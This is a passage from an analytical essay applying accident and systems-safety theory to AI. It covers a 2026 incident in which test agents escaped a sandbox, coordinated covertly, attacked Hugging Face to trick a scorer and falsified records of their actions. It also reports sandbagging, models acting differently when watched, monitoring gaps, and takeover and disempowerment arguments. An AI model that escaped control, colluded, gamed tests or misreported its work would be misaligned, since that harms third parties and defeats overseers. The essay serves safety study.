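These figures measure ability more than inclination, because the researchers asked for the escapes and switched off the model's safeguards. Mythos 5.2 still refused in 64 per cent of its runs. The monitor also caught nearly every escape that needed the most complicated steps. CMS's *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026) reports that AISI found in late 2025 that models could underperform on purpose when prompted to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously. A year later, 凤凰网 reports, AISI found that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether they are being monitored. The third premise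 is therefore true of some models in some tests, but how often it holds in ordinary use is unknown.

### What went wrong before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI describes the incident in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The agents were taking a test of hacking ability, and each was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Most ran on an internal model that OpenAI never meant to release and that had fewer safeguards than the versions its customers use.

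No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Agents that got stuck began to leave one another messages, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a separate inquiry by METR and Redwood Research, two groups that study AI risk. About 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason for joining was to learn how the test's scorer worked so that they could trick it. They believed the scorer would reject a right answer if they had cheated to get it, but it didn't check for cheating, so the attack gained them nothing.

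OpenAI had several chances to stop this:

- **Late May.** An internal team saw an agent using an earlier message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. The news did not reach the people who later handled the July incident.
- **4 and 5 July.** The agents' activity crashed an internal service. Security staff closed the holes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the messages. The people leading the response did not realise that the message board had existed, and OpenAI restarted the tests.
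- **8 July.** The agents had a new message board. OpenAI had programs that read its models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests.
- **16 July.** Hugging Face announced that it had found an intrusion. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, and staff connected the two events the next day.

The July repair resembles Shell's inquiry at Nanhai, which did not follow up the operators' suspicion. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) also emphasises the signs OpenAI missed or did not act on. *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (Fortune, 2026) notes that OpenAI did not know its agents were attacking anyone.

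OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because the company improved some of its monitoring with the incident in mind. But many agents wrote openly about what they were doing, and some noted that it was probably unauthorised. Nobody was reading this useful feedback, so the incident is strong evidence for Leveson's kind of explanation and weaker evidence that agents already hide their intentions from people.

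There are early signs of the second problem. In more than 7 per cent of the transcripts the outside investigators studied, agents had deliberately falsified records of their actions. The falsifications the investigators saw were all crude and aimed mainly at the scorer, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But an overseer who relied on those records would still have been misled.

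Most of what the public knows about OpenAI as an organisation comes from the company itself. It limited the outside inquiry to the agents' behaviour during one week, leaving out its safeguards and its own response. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) describes those limits as more frightening than the attack. A CAST analysis would need to establish who learned what in May and why it seemed reasonable not to pass it on, which the outsiders could not examine. Official investigators may find out. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists inquiries by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general, and warns investigators that talk of "rogue" agents draws attention away from managers' decisions.

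### Hazard analysis and insider threats

Supporters of STPA can reply that analysts use it to look for ways a loss could occur, whatever anyone intends. An analyst can list "the model passes because it recognises the test" as a loss scenario, alongside a broken sensor, and derive the constraint that the developer must not give a model new permissions because of tests the model can recognise. Analysts using the method's extension to security already consider that an attacker might fake feedback. At OpenAI, an analyst drawing the control structure would have looked for feedback from the agents to someone able to stop them, and could have discovered that the monitors weren't covering these tests.

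This reply works for limits that don't depend on the model's cooperation, such as an ordinary program that sends a charity's receipts only to the address on file. Where safety does depend on how the model chooses to behave, STPA can show that honest feedback is needed but can't provide it. Gaps in the analysis also matter more, because an agent can search for the few that would rarely be exposed by chance. OpenAI had tested its sandbox, but its agents got out by combining flaws that nobody had known about.

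Banks and intelligence agencies have long dealt with clever people who behave well only when they are being watched. In 1995 Barings, a British bank, collapsed after Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, lost more than £800 million. He also ran the office that recorded his trades, so London received false reports and kept sending him money. In 1994 an internal audit had recommended separating the two jobs. Banks now insist on that separation. Many also require staff to take two weeks' leave in a row, because a fraud that needs daily attention tends to be discovered when someone else does the job.

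Much of this carries over to AI agents. A company can give an agent only the access it needs, keep its records where it can't alter them, and require a second approval for dangerous actions. Developers also have advantages over banks, since they can read an agent's written reasoning and put the agent through the same situation a thousand times. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) conclude in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that known methods of this kind would have prevented the Hugging Face incident.

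However, insider-threat practice assumes that staff fear prison, that auditors understand the accounts about as well as the traders do, and that conspirators have trouble finding one another. If one employee in 100 is dishonest, two independent employees will both be dishonest in one pair in 10,000. Two copies of the same model may be much more alike, and if they always behaved the same way, the figure would stay at one in 100. OpenAI's agents fell between these two cases. Some refused to join the attack, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data, but hundreds of supposedly separate agents cooperated. A second copy is therefore a useful check, but a much weaker one than a second person.

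Kapoor and Narayanan accept that controlling agents is an unsolved problem and will stay feasible only with more investment as agents improve. Researchers quoted in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) go further, saying that better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents. The security-based reply is strongest for agents that their overseers can still understand and outnumber. It gets weaker as the agents' abilities pass those of the people and programs checking them.

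Strategic behaviour is a bigger problem for FRAM than for STPA, because FRAM explains accidents by ordinary variation in how people try to get their work done. The tanker spill needed three ordinary deviations on the same morning. If each happens independently on one day in 20, all three coincide about once every 22 years. Someone who controlled all three and wanted a spill could make them coincide the next day. A strategic agent could also mislead the analysts who observe its work.

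A FRAM analysis might still have caught the start of the trouble at OpenAI. According to the company, unauthorised communication often began when an agent left a note for its own later use and another agent came across it. FRAM analysts look for this kind of local improvisation. Once the agents were deliberately searching for ways around their limits, the outcome no longer depended on the chance variation that FRAM analyses, so FRAM could not have predicted it.

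### An accident that allows no second attempt

Even badly deceived overseers can learn from the resulting accident if they survive it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that they might not survive an accident involving sufficiently advanced AI.

One argument for treating advanced AI differently starts with how other technologies became safe. Engineers studied failures and built better versions. The US Navy created SUBSAFE after the *Thresher* sank, and Britain's nuclear industry adopted safety cases after the Windscale fire. Learning this way requires people to survive the accident and remain in control. An AI system far more capable than humans, pursuing goals that nobody intended, might kill everyone or take control permanently. Developers can learn from failures of weaker systems, but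 those systems could not have overpowered humanity if they had tried, so their behaviour may be a poor guide to that of a system that could. Developers' safety methods must therefore work the first time they are applied to such a system.

The premise about history is broadly right, though engineers have also learned a lot without accidents, for example by bending aircraft wings on the ground until they break. The premise that an AI system could do irreversible harm on this scale is the most disputed, and the record of industrial accidents can't settle it. The argument still holds if such harm is only a serious possibility, because even a small chance of human extinction would justify a great deal of caution.

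The premise that failures in weaker systems are poor evidence about stronger ones depends partly on the argument from strategic behaviour. If models behaved the same way whether or not they could get away with something, failures in weak models would be good evidence about strong ones. But a model that can recognise a test may also recognise when misbehaviour would fail, and hold back. Better ways of testing what a model does when it believes it is unobserved would therefore weaken both the argument from strategic behaviour and the argument from unrecoverable accidents.

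The lack of a second attempt is also a bigger problem for CAST, which needs an accident to analyse, than for STPA, which engineers can use on a system that doesn't exist yet. But STPA's prompts come from decades of earlier accidents, and they may omit whatever is new about a system more capable than its designers.

### Learning from near misses

Industries can learn from near misses before a disaster happens. In 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood a clearance to descend and nearly hit a hill on the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the hill, killing all 92 people on board. In 1976 NASA began to collect confidential reports of such near misses so that every airline could learn from them.

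AI developers and testers have now also had near misses. AISI describes a test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve. While trying to cheat, the model ran code on an outside service and tried to reach AISI's own systems, which set off an alert before it did any damage. A more serious incident, in which agents acted against real people during a hacking test, led AISI to pause its most dangerous tests. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that the institute then tightened internet access, began to monitor tests as they ran and reconsidered their design before resuming most of them.

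OpenAI put its largest planned training run of this type on hold and now requires reasoning to be monitored in the kinds of tests it had not monitored before. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This follows Leveson's advice to decide on the response in advance, although agents can do a lot in 30 minutes.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigators to look more deeply into whether a particular training run encouraged the behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the developer's repairs address the cause. A full inquiry could take weeks or months, by which time the developer may have a new model.

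Developers can learn the most about their own organisations from near misses. A warning that nobody passes on, or a monitor that nobody switched on, would be just as dangerous with a more capable model, and a company can correct both now. Near misses reveal less about agents that misbehave carefully. Suppose agents misbehave carelessly in 100 runs and carefully in ten, and monitors catch 90 of the careless cases and one of the careful ones. The incident file would contain 91 cases, all but one of them careless, while nine of the 19 missed cases would be careful. Repairs based on the file would mostly address carelessness. A model that waited until it was sure of success would produce no near misses.

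Investigators also need trustworthy records. AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* says that safety increasingly depends on, among other things, the ability to investigate incidents. In *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, Verma (2026) argues that AI companies quickly locked down their test environments after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with the models.

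### The precedent of nuclear weapons

Governments could not wait for a warhead to explode by accident in a city before improving the design, so in 1968 the United States set limits in advance. The chance of an accidental nuclear explosion had to be less than one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal storage and handling, and less than one in a million in a fire or crash. One of the designers' solutions was a switch that keeps power from the detonators until it receives a particular pattern of pulses. If the pattern has 24 pulses, each long or short, random electrical noise will match it about once in 17 million tries.

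Engineers can therefore guard against an accident that has never happened, such as an accidental nuclear explosion. But nuclear weapons engineers understood the physics and could draw on hundreds of US bomb tests. They also learned from lesser accidents, such as the 1968 crash at Thule, which spread plutonium and helped to end the practice of keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air. It is unclear how much of their good record was luck, given the near misses that Sagan studied. AI developers have no theory comparable to that physics for predicting what a new model will do.

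The switch also works because noise doesn't search for the pattern. A saboteur who knew the pattern could operate the switch on the first try, so the military also relies on guards and coded locks. Nuclear weapons safety is a good counterexample to the claim that people can learn only from disasters, but it helps less when the dangerous system is itself looking for a way past the safeguards.

### Will the warnings come first?

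Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to get usable warnings before a catastrophe. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they compared AI with electricity and the internet and rejected the view that it resembles a separate species. Their "continuity hypothesis" implies that dangerous behaviour will become obvious and public while agents are still bad at covering their tracks and far from able to do serious harm.

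They think the Hugging Face incident supports this. The harm was fairly small, the agents left plenty of evidence, and the public reacted fiercely. They see the incident mainly as a security failure and expect extra company spending to do more good on controlling agents than on alignment, the effort to give models the intended goals.

But in September 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan conceded that they had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a company is developing and testing a model, and had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also said they had underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular areas, such as hacking, because they had not allowed enough for its unevenness.

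The first concession is more damaging than it may look. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a 2025 conversation, Ajeya Cotra, who later helped investigate the attack, summarises one of Narayanan's reasons for expecting gradual progress: AI systems have to fail in real use to improve, and the public is reluctant to be experimented on. The main model in the attack had no public users and acquired its habits in OpenAI's own training runs, so public reluctance could not slow its development.

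People who worry most about alignment see the same events as confirming their concerns. Zvi Mowshowitz, a widely read AI blogger, calls them "exactly what has been predicted" (Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*). In *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, he complains that OpenAI treats a deep problem as a mostly prosaic one. One of the outside investigators writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that this major warning "might be the last one we get". The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to the 2025 essay, disputes the claim that control is enough without alignment.

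Kapoor and Narayanan had expected companies to take basic precautions, so the incident somewhat supports the people who predicted it. The two sides still disagree about what more capable agents will do and whether companies will act on warnings. The evidence on warnings is mixed. OpenAI had signs of trouble for about six weeks before the attack and did not connect them. It later changed a good deal, but only after the incident became public.

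Later incidents could help decide between the two views if investigators recorded who discovered each one and how long it took. In July 2026 the agents were active on their rebuilt message board for 11 days before OpenAI's alert, and Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. If the continuity hypothesis is right, developers should find such behaviour sooner as their monitoring improves, and before it does more harm. If delays grow, or victims keep finding out before developers do, there will be less reason to expect a warning before an unrecoverable accident.

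## Many AI systems acting together across society

OpenAI could switch off the agents that attacked Hugging Face because they all ran on its systems. No one has that control over all the AI systems in a society. Thousands of companies deploy agents for purposes that often conflict, and these agents increasingly interact with one another. No one designed the resulting system or could list all its parts. Automated trading put stock markets in this condition years ago, and the flash crash of 2010 shows what can go wrong.

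### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, American share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The price of an E-mini follows the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies. An automated program sold the contracts at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes much of the official account of what followed, and FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* gives the figures for the worst minutes.

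| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 2:32 | High-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and resell within moments) and others buy the contracts. Some of them sell shares to balance their purchases, which spreads the pressure to the stock market. |
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls by about 3 per cent. |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders pass contracts back and forth. They trade more than 27,000 but add only about 200 to their holdings. |
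| 2:45:28 | Buy orders have shrunk to less than 1 per cent of the morning's level. An automatic safeguard at the exchange pauses E-mini trading for five seconds. |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes, the price steadies, and it soon begins to recover. |
| 2:40 to 3:00 | In more than 300 shares and funds, over 20,000 trades take place at prices at least 60 per cent away from those at 2:40. |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is nearly back to its earlier price. |

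The selling program in effect used trading volume as a measure of how much the market could absorb. Heavy trading usually means there are plenty of buyers, but here high-frequency traders were passing the same contracts back and forth. Under the 9 per cent rule, those 27,000 trades alone required the sale of another 2,430 contracts, although the high-frequency traders had bought only 200 net. Google's quota adjuster failed in a similar way. It followed its rule correctly, but the figure it relied on no longer meant what its designers assumed.

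The high-frequency traders did not behave unusually either. Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-mini trade, including who bought and who sold, and found that these firms' holdings moved with prices in the same way during the crash as on the three days before. All the short-term traders together never held more than 6,000 contracts, and the fund was selling more than twelve times as many. (American prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with placing large orders that day which he meant to cancel. His orders may have made the imbalance worse, but they don't remove the feedback loop.)

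### The trading halts

The five-second pause worked because it gave buyers time to return. Individual shares had no such protection. Exchanges could halt the whole stock market, but only if the Dow Jones index fell by 10 per cent, and it fell by about 9 per cent.

In June 2010 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approved a trial rule that paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if their price moved by 10 per cent within five minutes. One mistaken trade could trigger this pause, so the SEC approved a replacement in 2012. According to the SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, exchanges now block trades outside a band around the share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most shares, the band is 5, 10 or 20 per cent either way. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

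The SEC also tightened the rules for the whole market. According to *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a fall of 7 or 13 per cent in the S&P 500 now stops all trading for 15 minutes, unless it comes late in the day, and a fall of 20 per cent closes the market until the next morning. TD Ameritrade notes that these halts were triggered on four days in March 2020. The rules have not ended such disturbances. On 24 August 2015, for example, the prices of many funds diverged from the value of the shares they held.

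### Cascades and shared failure

In a cascade, one failure causes others. Kolt and colleagues give the example of power cuts that cause internet outages, which then cause further power cuts. The size of a cascade depends on how many further failures each failure causes on average. If that average is 0.5, a single failure leads to an average of two failures in total, including the first. If it is 0.9, the total is ten. At 1 or more, the cascade may be limited only by the size of the network. A few new connections between systems can therefore be disastrous in a network where the average is already close to 1, even if they would be harmless in another.

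Errors and attacks can also spread between AI systems. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote 100 news articles in different styles. The model could answer about 96 per cent of factual questions from the original articles, but under 60 per cent after eight rewrites. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and current models would probably lose fewer facts. The report also cites an experiment in which one doctored image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. If each infected agent infects one more in every round, the attack can reach a million agents in 20 rounds.

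AI systems that never communicate can still fail together if they run on the same model. Suppose 100 hospitals each use a scheduling agent that fails on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, about one hospital has trouble on a typical day, and its neighbours can help. If all the agents run on one model and fail together, every hospital has trouble on the same day, three or four times a year. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so a regulator who checked only the reliability of each agent would see no difference. Ordinary software has already failed this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks at once.

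Hammond and colleagues suggest using a wider range of models and introducing updates gradually. Variety can make agents less compatible, though. In one of their experiments, they trained one driving model on the American rule for making way for an ambulance (move right) and another on the Indian rule (move left). Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in two. Gradual updates are the safer recommendation, because they limit how many services a bad update can reach and don't make the agents less compatible in the long run.

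### What groups of agents do

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents are trying to achieve. In miscoordination, agents share a goal but choose incompatible ways to reach it, as the driving models did. In conflict, agents have different goals and miss an outcome that all of them would prefer, as when fishing fleets empty a lake. In collusion, agents cooperate where people want them to compete, as when pricing programs keep prices high.

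The report also names seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Agents may hold private information, depend on one another in networks, face competition that favours ruthless behaviour, or react to one another in unstable loops. They may be unable to make promises that others can trust, form groups with abilities that no member has, or attack one another. More capable agents should coordinate better, but they may also be better at colluding or exploiting others. Making every agent faithful to its owner is not enough, because the owners' interests conflict. *Institutional AI* (2026) lists remedies that regulators already use against human cartels, such as audits and leniency for whistleblowers, but notes that agents' fluid identities are an obstacle. An agent caught fixing prices might return under a new name, which a company can't simply do.

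Even honest and competent agents can fail as a group. In *Agentic Societies Need a Social Harness* (2026), agents built on recent models tried to arrange meetings for professors and students. A single agent with all the information could have solved each task, but groups of up to seven agents had difficulty.

The largest of the newer experiments tested whether agents follow the crowd. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had 168,480 agents, built on 13 models, recommend songs from a list of 48. In groups that could see how many recommendations each song already had, early recommendations attracted more, and identical groups ended up with different favourites. When the counts were visible but the songs were in random order, the agents' recommendations moved about nine times as far from their independent judgement as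 people's had in a similar study published in 2006. The agents were also less likely than people to correct a bad start.

The comparison with people is rough, because the people listened to music and the agents read only titles and lyrics. More capable models herded less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level when songs were ranked by popularity. Today's best models may therefore herd less. But a company that needs a hundred thousand agents has a reason to choose small, cheap models, which herded the most.

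*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) studied how to enforce rules in a simulated town. In an earlier version of the town, nobody enforced the rules, and the result depended on the model. One population governed itself by discussion, while another lost all ten agents within four days. The new study used the most violent model. A program that checked every action and refused crimes before they took effect blocked 341 attempts in 18 runs, and no crime succeeded. Punishing agents afterwards worked much less well. In one set of runs, a punished agent typically committed its next crime within an hour of simulated time.

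The results also depended on who ran the checks. When one organisation ran them and cheated, it let through 71 crimes by its own agents and upheld all 55 of its false accusations against others. When every organisation checked a shared record for itself, the same cheating achieved nothing. But all three researchers had helped design the system they tested, and the agents had no way to attack it. A refusal rule also works only for actions that someone can define in advance, such as theft, so it can't decide whether a message is misleading.

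### Does calling AI "complex" help a regulator?

Kolt and colleagues argue that AI and the companies and infrastructure around it form a complex adaptive system. Its parts adjust to one another, and small causes can have very large effects. The response to the Flash Crash illustrates each of their three proposals.

The first proposal is to intervene early, with measures that work at scale. Border closures do most good before a disease has spread, which is also when governments know least about it. The SEC approved its first trading pauses in June 2010, when investigators had published only preliminary findings. Their final findings came out on 30 September, according to the *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* from the CFTC, which regulates futures such as the E-mini. Under this proposal, an AI regulator would obtain emergency powers before it needs them and automate some of its monitoring,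 because inspectors can't review what millions of agents do.

Kolt and colleagues also want rules that adapt, as the SEC's did when it replaced trading pauses with price bands. A regulator would have to collect information continuously and set dates for reviewing each rule. But a flexible rule may also be easy to revoke. President Biden's 2023 order on AI was flexible, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

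Their third proposal is to act on weaker evidence, such as the interim results of a safety test, when harm could spread quickly. How much weaker depends on how fast the harm grows. Suppose early action costs €1 million each time and only one alarm in ten is real. Acting on every alarm then costs €10 million for each real danger. If a real danger starts at €1 million of damage and doubles every week, waiting four weeks for better evidence costs €16 million, so the regulator should act early. If the damage instead grows by €1 million a week, the same wait costs €5 million, so the regulator should wait.

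Calling a system complex doesn't help the regulator identify which of these cases it faces, because ant colonies, cities and the weather are complex too. Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, argues that AI and university dropout have the same formal structure, so lessons from one apply to the other. But his comparison consists of verbal parallels, such as students and companies both adapting to rules, and these don't predict how often or how badly an AI system will fail. He also goes too far in calling simple models of cause and effect categorically inappropriate for such systems, since a rule as simple as a trading halt at 7 per cent works in a very complex market.

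The label is more useful when it leads to something measurable. Kolt and colleagues expect less severe risks from AI in closed settings than from AI with many connections to other systems. Regulators could test this by recording how many outside systems the AI could reach in each incident and how many the failure affected.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that a society could also lose control slowly, without any crash, even if every AI system did what its owner asked. People steer institutions through feedback, some of it deliberate, as when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also steer them without trying, because companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Pay for work has made up around 60 per cent of the American economy for more than a century, so a government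 that ruined its workers would soon ruin its own finances.

The argument then runs as follows:

1. AI becomes better and cheaper than people at most work, and competition forces companies and governments to use it.
2. People earn less and pay less tax, so institutions depend on them less.
3. Institutions then have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to make them.
4. Losses in one area spread to others, as when rich companies use their money to shape laws and public opinion.
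5. In the end people can't influence what happens to them, and may not even be able to secure food and shelter.

The best evidence comes from "rentier states", which are funded by oil or similar income. Political scientists have found that governments tend to be less answerable to citizens whose taxes they don't need. Norway is an exception, since it was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that strong institutions can survive without the government depending on its citizens' taxes. But Norway still needs its people to work, so it tests only part of the argument.

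One objection is that institutions can keep each other in check. If wages collapsed, for example, a government could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this only shifts the burden, because people would then depend on a government that no longer depended on them. This dependence makes the remedy risky but doesn't show that it would fail. Pensioners already live largely on public money, and politicians court them because they vote. No society has tested whether voters would keep this influence if hardly anyone worked.

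AI could also help people notice the problem and organise against it. This is a serious objection, since a faithful adviser for every citizen would be a new source of power. But the people who stood to gain from the change would have advisers too, and competition can produce an outcome that no participant chose, as it did in the Flash Crash. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress, which has been a good assumption so far. It is much less certain that people would lose their votes and property in practice if institutions didn't need their work.

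### The control structure for a society

Leveson's diagrams of control run from the machine up to the legislature, and one can draw the same diagram for AI. In late 2026 its main controllers are these:

| Controller | Powers | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Since August 2026, it can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers | Developers' documents and incident reports, and its own evaluations |
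| US federal government | It publishes voluntary standards and can investigate companies under general laws, but no regulator has a specific power to block a dangerous model | Mostly what companies volunteer, and inquiries after harm |
| California | It requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents | Incident reports and quarterly risk summaries |
| Developers | They can change, restrict or withdraw their models | Records of their own models' use |
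| Companies that use agents | They choose the model, its permissions and which actions need approval | Their own records and complaints |
| The public | People vote, sue, and choose what to buy and where to work | News and personal experience |

**Nobody has a full record of the dealings between different companies' agents.** Kirilenko and colleagues could reconstruct the Flash Crash because the exchange had recorded both sides of every trade. If agents from three developers set off a cascade, each developer would have only its own part of the record. A shared record, like the one in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town, is one way to fill this gap, at least for actions such as payments that a program can check.

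Regulators also lack a full list of which essential services rely on which models, so they can't tell whether a faulty update to one model would affect ten hospitals or a thousand. Hammond and colleagues recommend documenting these dependencies. A confidential register covering hospitals, banks and power companies would be a cheap first step.

The hardest part to supply is a way to stop many agents at once. A developer can suspend its own model, and the Commission can restrict one through a legal process, but nobody can quickly pause agents from several developers that are reacting to one another. Trading halts work because trouble shows up in prices within seconds, all trades in a market pass through exchanges that must obey the same rules, and a five-minute wait harms few people. Agents that write emails and programs meet none of these conditions. Automated markets for advertising or electricity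 come closer, so regulators could introduce halts there first.

The European Union and the United States have no common superior, whereas the two commands that controlled aircraft over northern Iraq shared a commander, though a distant one. If the European Commission bars a model from Europe, the model can still run in America and affect Europeans through the companies they deal with.

Influence also runs up the diagram, since companies lobby the governments that regulate them. STAMP can represent this, but someone at the top must still want the constraints to hold. In a democracy that is the public, whose control Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken. They propose measuring AI's share of the economy separately from the shares of labour and capital, and counting how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Neither measure alone would show that people were losing influence. Governments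 would also need to track whether laws still follow what most voters want, and whether that changes as less of their revenue comes from taxes on wages.
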